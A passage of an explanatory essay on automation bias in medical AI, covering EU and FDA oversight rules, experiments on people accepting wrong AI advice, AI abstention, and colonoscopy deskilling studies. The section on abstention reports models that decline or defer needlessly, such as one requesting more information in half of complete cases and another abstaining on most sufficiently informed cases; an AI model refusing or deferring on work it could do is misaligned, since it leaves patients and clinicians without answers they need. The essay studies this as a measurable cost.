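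Hospitals could test for this by collecting the assistant's real mistakes and checking what colour the light would have shown for each. If many are orange or green, the models share too many errors for the light to be a useful warning. Hospitals would also need to count false alarms, because wrong suggestions are much rarer in practice than in the trial.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

European law mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider (usually the company that develops the system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build in safeguards, specify measures for the organisation that uses the system, or do both.

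The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to stay aware that people tend to follow such output automatically or rely on it too much. This applies especially to systems that give people information or recommendations for a decision.

A doctor can be aware of this tendency and still accept a wrong suggestion. The Lahore doctors had 20 hours of training that included critical evaluation of AI output, far more than a warning on a screen would provide, and the planted errors still lowered their scores. The training may have reduced the effect, but the trial couldn't test this because it had no untrained group.

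*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses too much on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can change the layout of a warning, but the hospital controls how many patients a doctor has to see in an hour.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. There is no such requirement for a diagnosis. A second doctor who has seen neither the suggestion nor the first doctor's conclusion would be a more independent check than one doctor who knows about automation bias, but would cost a hospital far more.

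The high-risk duties do not yet apply. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, from the law firm Cooley, explains that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that help employers choose staff, have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices, has until 2 August 2028, a year later than before. A diagnostic assistant will probably have the 2028 deadline if it counts as a medical device. The deadlines were postponed mainly because the technical standards companies need to show compliance were not ready.

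Some assistants may be exempt from the duties for longer. According to Cooley, a provider that lawfully put a system on the market before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. Suppliers update some assistants every few weeks, so it matters a great deal whether new weights or a rewritten system prompt count as a significant change. The amendment also weakened a separate duty on providers and the organisations that use their systems, which previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. The Commission and member states must now support them in developing that understanding.

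### The American exemption for software that a doctor can review

American law uses the role of the reviewing doctor to determine which software needs regulation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software, but in 2016 Congress excluded decision support software that meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026, replacing a 2022 version, and issued another version on 29 January. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the 29 January version, contains the criteria and many examples, some of which appear in the table.

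| To be exempt, the software must | Example that would not qualify |
|---|---|
| Not analyse medical images or signals | A program that measures the waves on a heart trace |
| Work with medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines | A program that analyses continuous glucose readings |
| Support a health professional with recommendations | A program that advises patients directly |
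| Enable the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently | A program for urgent decisions |

The last criterion, which matters most for automation bias, is that the developer must intend doctors to rely mainly on their own judgement and must give them enough information to do so. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it uses and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also flag missing or unexpected information about the patient. For the man with chest pain, it could warn that the record contains blood pressure from only one arm, so that the doctor could measure the other.

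An assistant intended for that man would not be exempt, because he may need treatment within minutes. The FDA reasons that urgency increases automation bias by leaving too little time to consider other information. The same software might escape regulation if its developer intended it for slower decisions. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules for a program that recommends either a specialist or simpler treatment to patients with chronic low back pain, but it does intend to enforce them if the program is for back pain after an accident.

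Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the FDA's position on automation bias controversial, because doctors make urgent decisions all the time and the agency's only cited evidence is an aeronautics article from 2004. Newer evidence, including the Lahore trial, supports the FDA's concern about the bias but casts doubt on its distinction between urgent and non-urgent decisions. The Lahore doctors faced no emergency and could consult other resources, yet the planted errors still misled many of them, so having enough time to review a suggestion doesn't guarantee a good review. But the trial did not directly test the FDA's criterion, since software that followed all the agency's recommendations might give doctors more information for checking its suggestions than ChatGPT did.

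The wording on urgency has also been unclear. The National Law Review noted that the 6 January version removed most of the language that automatically disqualified software for urgent decisions under the third criterion, but kept it in at least one place. The 29 January version states under the fourth criterion that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not qualify.

In 2022 the FDA required exempt software to offer more than one recommendation. It now allows a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate. In its example, a program suggests a diagnosis based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results. The alternatives must be highly improbable, and a doctor must review and finalise the diagnosis. The FDA has promised not to enforce the rules for such single-answer programs, which is weaker than a legal exemption.

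*LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes a randomised experiment in which radiologists were more at risk of following wrong advice when the model presented a list of possible diagnoses. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most. The 2022 rule may therefore have protected patients less than it seemed to, even though a list reminds the doctor that the first answer may be wrong. The new rule relies on the software to judge that the alternatives are highly improbable, but an assistant that has wrongly ruled out a torn aorta will be just as likely to show a single answer as one that has ruled it out correctly.

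For all these criteria, the FDA looks at what the developer intends and what the software shows. It does not generally require evidence that doctors catch the software's mistakes. Under the guidance, developers may "in some cases" need usability tests of whether doctors can review the basis for a recommendation. A test in which doctors correctly explain where a recommendation came from would not show whether they would reject a wrong one.

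### Whether human review excuses a flawed system

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, made the general case against such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. They often fail to notice an algorithm's mistakes, and they override it when it is right. He also argues that the policies do harm by making flawed algorithms seem acceptable. An agency can adopt a system too inaccurate to decide alone, justify it by pointing to the official who has the final say, and blame that official when something goes wrong.

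Green proposes that institutions take over responsibility from the individual reviewer. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that justification and decide whether to approve it.

The FDA's exemption fits the argument closely, because the presence of a reviewing doctor is one reason the agency doesn't examine the software. A supplier could respond to poor test results by stressing that doctors make the final decision, but this wouldn't make the suggestions more accurate. Article 14 is less open to this objection because it is one of several requirements for high-risk systems, and the law treats oversight as protection against risks that remain after a provider has met the others.

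Green's examples come from government. Reviewing advice should be easier in medicine, because a doctor has years of training in the subject, can examine the patient and can often order a test that settles the question. The Penda study suggests that clinicians can do better with an assistant than alone, but it doesn't show how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught.

The best reply to Green is that human review can work, and that a hospital can measure whether it does. This is consistent with much of Green's criticism, since Green also wants evidence before anyone relies on oversight, but not with the conclusion that a poor result in one setting counts against human review in general. The 2026 Lahore trial supports this reply, because changing what doctors saw produced a measurable improvement.

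Such a measurement has to include two rates. Suppose a fraction e of the assistant's suggestions are wrong. The doctor corrects a fraction c of the wrong ones, and replaces a fraction f of the right ones with something wrong. Without review, the fraction of wrong decisions is e. With review, it is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

so review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if

e × c > (1 − e) × f

If 5% of suggestions are wrong and doctors correct 62% of those, review reduces errors overall as long as doctors wrongly change fewer than 3.3% of the right ones. If only 1% of suggestions are wrong, that limit falls to 0.6%. A doctor who rejected every suggestion would catch every planted error but would be a poor reviewer, because they would also reject all the right suggestions. Doctors wrongly changing right suggestions could also explain why the model in Lahore scored higher alone than doctors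 did with its help, although some of those doctors may not have consulted it.

Review that fails this test can still be worthwhile if it prevents mistakes much worse than those it adds. Ordering an unnecessary scan is a mistake, but giving anti-clotting drugs to a patient with a torn aorta may be fatal. A hospital should therefore count dangerous errors separately.

The hospital could estimate c without risk to real patients by putting wrong suggestions into simulated records that resemble its own cases. The errors should include mistakes the assistant has actually made. If doctors catch 62 out of 100 independent errors, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. The hospital could estimate f by including sound suggestions in the same exercise, but measuring a rate of 1 or 2% well takes many more cases. Doctors who know they are being tested may be unusually careful, so the hospital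 should also compare the results with what happened to real patients.

These estimates go out of date. A new model makes different mistakes, and doctors who have worked with an assistant for years may become less able to judge a case without it. Estimates from doctors also don't apply to the public, who have much less medical knowledge with which to recognise a wrong answer.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers recognise automation bias. The two rates would not settle every such question, and someone would still have to choose acceptable values for each medical use. But they would replace a statement about a doctor's awareness with a result that another hospital could try to reproduce. The EU postponed its high-risk duties to allow more time for the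 standards, so the people writing them could still require providers to report both rates.

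## Wrong answers that people accept with more confidence

Members of the public can't check advice against medical training, so their best protection may be to notice when they don't know the answer and ask someone who does. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether advice from an AI makes people less likely to admit that they don't know. They ran five online experiments with 3,132 people in all. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon, and could always decline to answer. Some, chosen at random, also had access to an AI model.

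### Why the advice had to be wrong

The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, and a model (Step 3.5 Flash, from StepFun) that got almost all of them wrong. They did this because it is sensible to repeat a reliable assistant's answers, so a drop in "I don't know" responses would have proved little if the advice had been good. If people with access to this model still said "I don't know" less often, the reason couldn't be that they had learned the right answers.

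In the first experiment, people asked the live model, which failed to respond to about 10% of requests. To rule out any effect of these failures in the second experiment (Study 1b), the researchers stored three of the model's replies to each question and showed one at random to anyone who asked. People without the AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, and people with it declined 3%. The table gives the results of all five experiments as percentages of questions.

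| Study | Paid for accuracy | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36 | 6 | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44 | 3 | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| 2 | Yes | 21 | 2 | 33 | 17 |
| 3 | No | 32 | 2 | 28 | 11 |
| 3 | Yes | 41 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 4 | No | 35 | 1 | 27 | 7 |
| 4 | Yes | 39 | 7 | 27 | 14 |

People in Study 2 also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without the AI or payment, their average confidence was 30 and they got 28% right, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. With the AI, their average confidence was 76, but they got only 10% right.

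People with the AI seem to have copied it most of the time. Two of the 18 stored replies named a colour that the graders accepted, so someone who copied every reply would get at most 11% right on average. Unpaid people with access to the AI got between 7% and 11% right. Copying this often is unusual, because people normally give too little weight to advice. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research in which people moved only about a third of the way from their own estimate towards an adviser's.

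The AI reduced the number of correct answers as well as the number of "I don't know" responses. In Study 2, out of every 1,000 questions, unpaid people without the AI answered "I don't know" to 173, got 276 right and got 551 wrong. Those with it answered "I don't know" to 14, got 100 right and got 886 wrong. The fall in "I don't know" responses accounts for 159 of the 335 additional wrong answers, and the fall in correct answers accounts for the other 176. In Studies 3 and 4, the fall in correct answers accounts for a little over a third of the additional wrong answers.

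Some people who followed the AI may have acted reasonably by Fok and Weld's standard, which considers what a person could have known at the time. People never saw the model's name, and someone used to good answers from chatbots could sensibly have expected good answers here. Where answers were unpaid, a wrong one also carried no penalty, so people had no reason to decline. The graders counted blank replies and random typing as declining, so part of the 44% in Study 1b may reflect a lack of effort. The rise in confidence is harder to explain in these ways, because people didn't have to say they were sure.

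### What ten cents a question changed

In Studies 2 to 4, half the people earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. Answering therefore makes money on average only if the chance of being right is above 50%.

The researchers predicted that payment would make people decline more often, and that access to AI would weaken this effect. The prediction failed in all three experiments. In Study 2, payment had no significant effect on declining, with or without the AI. The researchers suspected that people had forgotten the rule, so in Study 3 they repeated it with every question. Payment then raised the share of declined questions by 9 percentage points without the AI and by 6 points with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Access to the AI still lowered the share by about 33 points among people who were paid and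 30 among those who weren't.

Payment made people rely on the AI less. In Study 3, they consulted it on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and the share of correct answers rose from 11 to 16%. Payment did not improve the accuracy of people without the AI in Studies 3 and 4, so the improvement probably came from rejecting bad advice rather than from trying harder.

Even with this improvement, they would have been far better off declining every question. Under the payment rule, paid participants in Study 3 who had the AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, while those without it would lose about 3 cents.

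In Study 4, the AI's reply appeared automatically beside each question, as it does in some search engines, and the results were much the same. Removing the need to ask for advice therefore doesn't make people more cautious. This is relevant to tools such as AI Consult, which gives clinicians its opinion without being asked.

### Whether it is rational to rely on a good tool

One objection is that nobody would choose an assistant that is nearly always wrong. Wharton Executive Education (2026) points out that people have always deferred to doctors and lawyers, and that this is "not necessarily unwise". Answering the objection requires knowing how much people gain from right advice as well as how much they lose from wrong advice.

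*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) measured both how often people accept a chatbot's wrong answers and how confident they are in their answers. In the first experiment, 359 people solved seven puzzles, each with a wrong answer that comes to mind at once. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. About two thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others.

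People without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71% when its advice was right and 31% when it was wrong, although they consulted it on only about half of the puzzles. Those who consulted it followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. This gap of only 13 points is far from appropriate reliance by the definition Raees and Papangelis adopt. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

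Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts an AI's answer with little scrutiny and stops reasoning about the problem. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone uses a tool, such as a calculator, for part of a task but keeps thinking. Across their three experiments, they classed 73% of the cases in which someone consulted a faulty chatbot as surrender. That figure is probably too high, because it counts everyone who gave the chatbot's wrong answer, and some would have given it anyway. The wrong answer was always the tempting one, and people without a chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong.

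The three accuracy rates are enough to calculate when access to an assistant helps on average. Let a₀ be people's accuracy alone, aᵣ their accuracy when the advice is right, and a_w their accuracy when it is wrong. If the advice is right a fraction p of the time, average accuracy with access is

p × aᵣ + (1 − p) × a_w

and this exceeds a₀ when

p > (a₀ − a_w) / (aᵣ − a_w) = (46 − 31) / (71 − 31) = 37.5%

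The unrounded rates give 36%. An assistant that was right 95% of the time would raise average accuracy from 46% to 69%. The objection is correct about averages, and Shaw and Nave largely agree with it. They write that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may be the best choice where the system is statistically better than the person.

The break-even point depends on how well people do without help. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. They solved 64% of the puzzles alone, 81% with right advice and 46% with wrong advice, so the chatbot would have to be right about 53% of the time to help them. Payment and feedback together also raised the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 20% to 42%. It is unclear how much of this increase came from the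 feedback, which doctors rarely get so quickly.

All these rates come from a chatbot that was wrong about half the time. People who had used a more accurate one for months might check it less, and so gain more from right advice and lose more from wrong advice. In the extreme case where they copied every answer, their accuracy would equal the assistant's, and the break-even point would be their accuracy without it, which was 46% in the first experiment. Almost any assistant that a hospital would consider buying should be well above that.

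### When some mistakes cost more than others

The calculation gives equal weight to all mistakes, but in medicine they are rarely equally bad. Suppose 10,000 patients arrive with chest pain and 100 have a torn aorta. An assistant diagnoses the other 9,900 correctly but misses every tear, so it is 99% accurate. Suppose also that doctors respond to its advice as people responded to Shaw and Nave's chatbot. The counts below only illustrate the arithmetic, because doctors diagnose patients far more accurately than most people solve trick puzzles.

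| | Doctors alone | Doctors with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Missed tears, out of 100 | 54 | 69 |
| Other mistakes, out of 9,900 | 5,346 | 2,871 |
| All mistakes | 5,400 | 2,940 |

The assistant prevents 2,475 lesser mistakes, such as unnecessary scans, and causes 15 more missed tears. It does more good than harm only if missing a tear is less than 165 times as bad as a typical lesser mistake. A hospital that considers a missed tear 200 times as bad should reject this assistant, even though the assistant nearly halves the total number of mistakes.

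The harm comes from the errors being concentrated among patients with tears. If the assistant's 1% error rate were the same for all patients, it would miss only one tear in 100, and doctors using it would miss about 29 instead of 54.

Some users are also more likely than others to follow wrong advice. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those with higher scores on an intelligence test were less likely to. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people to tell real faces from artificial ones, with guidance that was right half the time. People with a more positive attitude to AI did worse when they believed the guidance came from an AI, but trust in humans made no difference among those who believed it came from humans. Average results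 may therefore understate the risk to the users most enthusiastic about AI.

### Film trivia and a weak model

Neither set of experiments resembles a decision about one's health. A person could win or lose at most 60 cents on the film questions, and a wrong answer about the colour of a cartoon turtle harms nobody. Patients have much stronger reasons to be careful, and the fact that even 10 cents had an effect suggests that some of them would be. But they may also be frightened or in pain, and medical questions are often harder to check than a detail in a film. The physicians in Lahore followed planted errors in their own field, so expertise and a serious subject don't remove the problem.

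The model, Step 3.5 Flash, was also weaker than those many people use. In July 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues put the same six questions to three stronger models. By their list of acceptable answers, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got five right. Someone who copied either of them would have scored 83%, about three times what people scored alone, so the copying that looks foolish with Step 3.5 Flash would have been an excellent strategy with either of these models.

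All three models failed on the hardest question, about what vehicle a character called Monica drives in an Italian comedy. GPT-5.5's answer was a scooter, Gemini's was that she has no car of her own, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's was the wrong model of Toyota. Anyone who asked two of them would have noticed that their answers differed, but the experiments didn't record whether people checked other sources.

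Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people say "I don't know" as rarely when the advice is usually right. People probably would, since a better record gives them more reason to trust the next answer. Most of their answers would then be right, but they would say "I don't know" just as rarely on the few questions where it was still the best response.

Results on other tasks are less bleak. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 5.3 points higher than without help, though that difference could be due to chance. People adopted wrong AI answers more often than not, but many would probably have got such hard questions wrong anyway. Showing two answers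 may also do less harm than showing one confident answer.

In *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026), Shaw says that the puzzles demonstrate the effect cleanly but don't fully represent how people use AI. Both sets of experiments provide good evidence that people can accept wrong answers with more confidence than they had in their own, but little evidence of how often this happens outside the laboratory. That depends mainly on how often the assistant is wrong.

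### An assistant that says "I don't know"

If people stop saying "I don't know", perhaps the assistant should sometimes say it instead. If all mistakes are equally bad, it should decline when its answer has less than a 37.5% chance of being right. Below that break-even point, an answer does more harm than good, assuming that people who get no answer do as well as they would alone.

When some mistakes are worse, the threshold depends on what the answer says. Right advice raises accuracy by 25 points and wrong advice lowers it by 15. If a missed tear is 200 times as bad as a lesser mistake, advice that rules out a tear is worth showing only if the odds that it is right exceed

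(15 × 200) / 25 = 120 to 1

or 99.2%. Advice that suggests a tear is worth showing even if it has only a 0.3% chance of being right, although doctors would soon ignore an assistant that did this for every patient. A single rule such as "answer only when 90% sure" would therefore hide some useful warnings and show some dangerous reassurance.

An AI may influence clinicians even when it withholds a prediction. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians, who decided how to treat patients with sudden breathing failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, a chronic lung disease, or any combination of these. Some clinicians always saw the AI's scores for all three conditions. For others, the AI withheld the scores that were likely to mislead and displayed the message "the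 model defers to you". The table shows the results for the conditions on which the AI's prediction was likely to mislead.

| | Clinician alone | Wrong AI prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |

(The second row is a percentage of the cases that needed no treatment, and the third is a percentage of those that did.) Withholding the prediction removed almost all of the additional unnecessary treatments but none of the additional missed ones. The clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it wasn't one. They may also have paid more attention to the conditions for which they saw a score. An assistant that showed a score for a heart attack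 but withheld one for a torn aorta could therefore draw a doctor's attention away from the tear.

This was close to a best case for withholding predictions, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which ones to withhold, while a real assistant has to estimate when it is wrong. Experience with such tools may help. When the AI withheld its prediction, missed treatments rose by only 2 points among clinicians who had used such tools before, compared with 13 points among the rest. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, which may explain the difference.

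When an AI declines to answer one question, it can also affect how people treat its next answer. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight decisions about personal finance. For each decision, people chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice. For some people, the AI declined to advise on two of the first six decisions. The researchers then measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two.

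Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, acceptance was 53% if the AI had sometimes declined to advise and 38% if it had always advised. The AI's occasional refusals seem to have kept these people from becoming less willing to listen. Among everyone else, acceptance was 68% if the AI had sometimes declined and 73% if it hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. The self-rated experts also found the task less mentally demanding when the AI sometimes declined. Wolczynski and colleagues present this lower demand as the reason for the higher acceptance, but by their own estimate it accounts for only about 2 of the 15 points.

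The advice in this experiment was always right, and the AI declined to advise on randomly chosen decisions. The experiment therefore shows that declining can keep confident users receptive to good advice, but it can't show whether declining protects anyone from bad advice. If the later advice had been wrong, the same receptiveness would have been over-reliance. A hospital whose senior doctors ignore a reliable assistant might benefit if the assistant gave advice less often, but one whose doctors already accept too much advice might not.

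### The cost of declining too often

An assistant that withholds answers to avoid misleading people can lose the benefit if it also withholds right answers. With Shaw and Nave's rates, suppose an assistant is right on 950 questions out of 1,000 and withholds all 50 of its wrong answers. This prevents 7.5 mistakes. But withholding a right answer lowers accuracy on that question by 25 percentage points, so withholding 30 of them by accident causes 7.5 mistakes. Even if the assistant recognises every wrong answer, it can therefore withhold no more than about 3% of its right ones without causing more mistakes than it prevents.

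Current models seem far from this. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave models the records of 50 artificial patients, each at four stages of completeness. Qwen 3.8 27B first had to either diagnose or abstain, and it made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones. In a second test on the same records, it could also ask for one more piece of information or pass the case to a clinician. It then corrected or passed on 14 of the 32 cases it had got wrong, but it no longer diagnosed correctly 43 of the 105 it had got right. It also made new errors, so the total number of wrong diagnoses hardly changed. Even with the complete record, Qwen asked for more information in half of the cases, compared with 6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 2% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

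A patient who is passed to a clinician may still get the right diagnosis, but the handover takes time, which a man with a torn aorta may not have. Members of the public who use an assistant because they can't get an appointment may have no clinician to be passed to.

*Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) found both unjustified diagnoses and unnecessary abstentions in psychiatry, although it explicitly allowed the models to abstain. Most models diagnosed more than 60% of the cases that experts had judged to contain too little information, and Gemma-3-27B diagnosed over 90%. Mistral-3.1-24B abstained more often on these cases, but it also abstained on nearly 60% of the cases that did contain enough information. A supplier that reports only its assistant's rate of unjustified diagnoses could improve that figure by making the assistant abstain more, so a hospital should also ask how often it abstains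 when a case contains enough information.

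## Colonoscopy with AI, and what happens when it is switched off

When an AI assistant abstains or breaks down, its user has to manage without it. Single-session experiments, such as those in which doctors followed planted errors, can't show whether months of working with an assistant make people less able to manage alone. Colonoscopy offers better evidence. In this examination, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera on a flexible tube through the large bowel and looks for growths. Some of these are adenomas, which the doctor removes because they can turn into cancer. AI systems now analyse the video during the examination and draw a box around anything that looks like a growth.

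The usual measure of how well endoscopists search is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Endoscopists with higher rates prevent more cancers. The rate does not reflect how many adenomas they find in each examination, so finding one of four adenomas counts the same as finding all four.

### A fall of six points in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. They compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before and after its introduction. The 19 endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations beforehand (226 of 795) and in 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648), a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). They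 averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The centres were taking part in a randomised trial in which the AI turned on or off automatically depending on the date. This makes examinations with and without AI in the same months fairly comparable. However, the six-point fall comes from comparing patients before and after AI was introduced, and the randomisation doesn't make those two groups comparable. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the paper doesn't make clear whether the centres assigned all the later patients at random.

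The patients did change, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the centres could then take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the heavier workload could have tired or rushed the doctors. But at least some of the new examinations replaced screening, so the total workload may have risen much less than the number of examinations in the study.

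A change in the mix of patients seems a more serious problem. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower. They could not adjust for everything, because the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients and the study has no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, when they do most of their searching.

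The examinations with AI also suggest that the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Endoscopists using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of these examinations, down from 28.4% without it a few months earlier, though the drop could be due to chance. In another trial, the same AI system had raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken 28.4% to about 34%. Reliance on AI might have made the doctors worse even while they were using it, but a change in the patients would explain the result just as well.

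The fall was also uneven. The rate among the five women endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two thirds of the overall fall, while the fall among the 14 men was small enough to be due to chance. At the centre with the highest rate before AI, the rate fell by 12.1 points. Doctors with an unusually high rate in one period often have one closer to average in the next, even if nothing has changed.

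### Lost skill or changed habits

Even if AI caused the fall, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues think that doctors who are used to AI may be less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when AI was on. A doctor who has learned to wait for AI to mark polyps may search less when it is off. This would be as bad for the patient as a loss of skill, but it should be easier to reverse.

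A Norwegian trial gives some support to this explanation. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the percentage of examinations in which the endoscopists found a growth at least 5 millimetres across.

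| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| Six experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

Only the inexperienced group's improvement while using AI was statistically significant. The results don't rule out a modest lasting fall, of up to about 5 points, in the experienced group. Pedersen and colleagues point out that when the Polish doctors' unaided work got worse, they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The decline may therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI. But AI had not helped the experienced Norwegians find more growths, so they may never have relied on it much.

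*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI in only one study, the Polish one. Budzyń and colleagues, who include an author of the Norwegian trial, call their own study "hypothesis-generating" in their reply to van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). The reply has the same title as the Polish study.

### Three years in Japan, and a different reading of the same data

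*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no decline in detection over a much longer period. A Japanese centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms with and without it. The researchers matched similar patients, which left 2,356 examinations of each kind between 2021 and 2023. They tracked detection with a running total of how far results were above or below an expected rate. Endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations before AI arrived kept improving in the rooms without it, while those who had started below 25% showed no significant change.

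*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) says the study covered 53 endoscopists. The study is good evidence that unaided detection doesn't have to fall when doctors use AI about half the time. It is weaker evidence that using AI improved their skills, because doctors may improve over three years of practice anyway and the study had no group that never used AI. An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it the "first robust evidence" that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists. That claim is too strong for a study of one centre without random assignment, and the editorial also notes that developers of the AI system were among the researchers.

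*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter the journal published in February, interprets the same data differently. It points out that endoscopists without AI found significantly more adenomas of 6 millimetres or larger, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that the AI may draw doctors' attention to tiny growths, which are mostly harmless, and away from dangerous ones. The detection rate would hide this, because a tiny adenoma counts as much as a large one.

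The differences are too large and consistent to be chance, but they could come from differences between the patients. The centre did not assign patients at random, and matching can only adjust for recorded characteristics. If staff sent a few more patients with worrying symptoms to the rooms without AI, doctors there would find more cancers however well they searched. Invasive cancers are also usually harder to miss than small adenomas, so it would be surprising if AI made doctors miss more than half of the cancers.

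Randomised trials are better evidence on this point, and they don't show such a harm. Zhou cites an analysis of 22 studies in which doctors found advanced growths (cancers and the more dangerous adenomas) in 12.7% of patients with AI and 11.5% without. *Late‐breaking trials in IBD* summarises a later trial with 1,373 participants, in which doctors found advanced adenomas in 5.5% with AI and 7.6% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The letter is still right that a higher detection rate doesn't prove that AI prevents cancer. In 2025, the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against these systems because the evidence on later cancers and deaths was so uncertain.

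The letter also differs from the Polish study in that it compares examinations with and without AI in the same years, so it concerns distraction by a tool that is switched on. Neither the letter nor the Japanese study can explain what happened in Poland, where the average number of advanced adenomas per unaided examination barely changed.

The Polish result could also affect how researchers interpret randomised trials. If using AI makes doctors worse when they work without it, a trial that compares their results with and without AI will exaggerate its benefit. In Poland, AI seemed to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but the rate before anyone used it was 28.4%. Zhou replies that this can't explain the results of earlier trials unless the doctors in their comparison groups had also been using AI, which someone would have to check trial by trial.

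### Engineers who never learned and accountants who forgot

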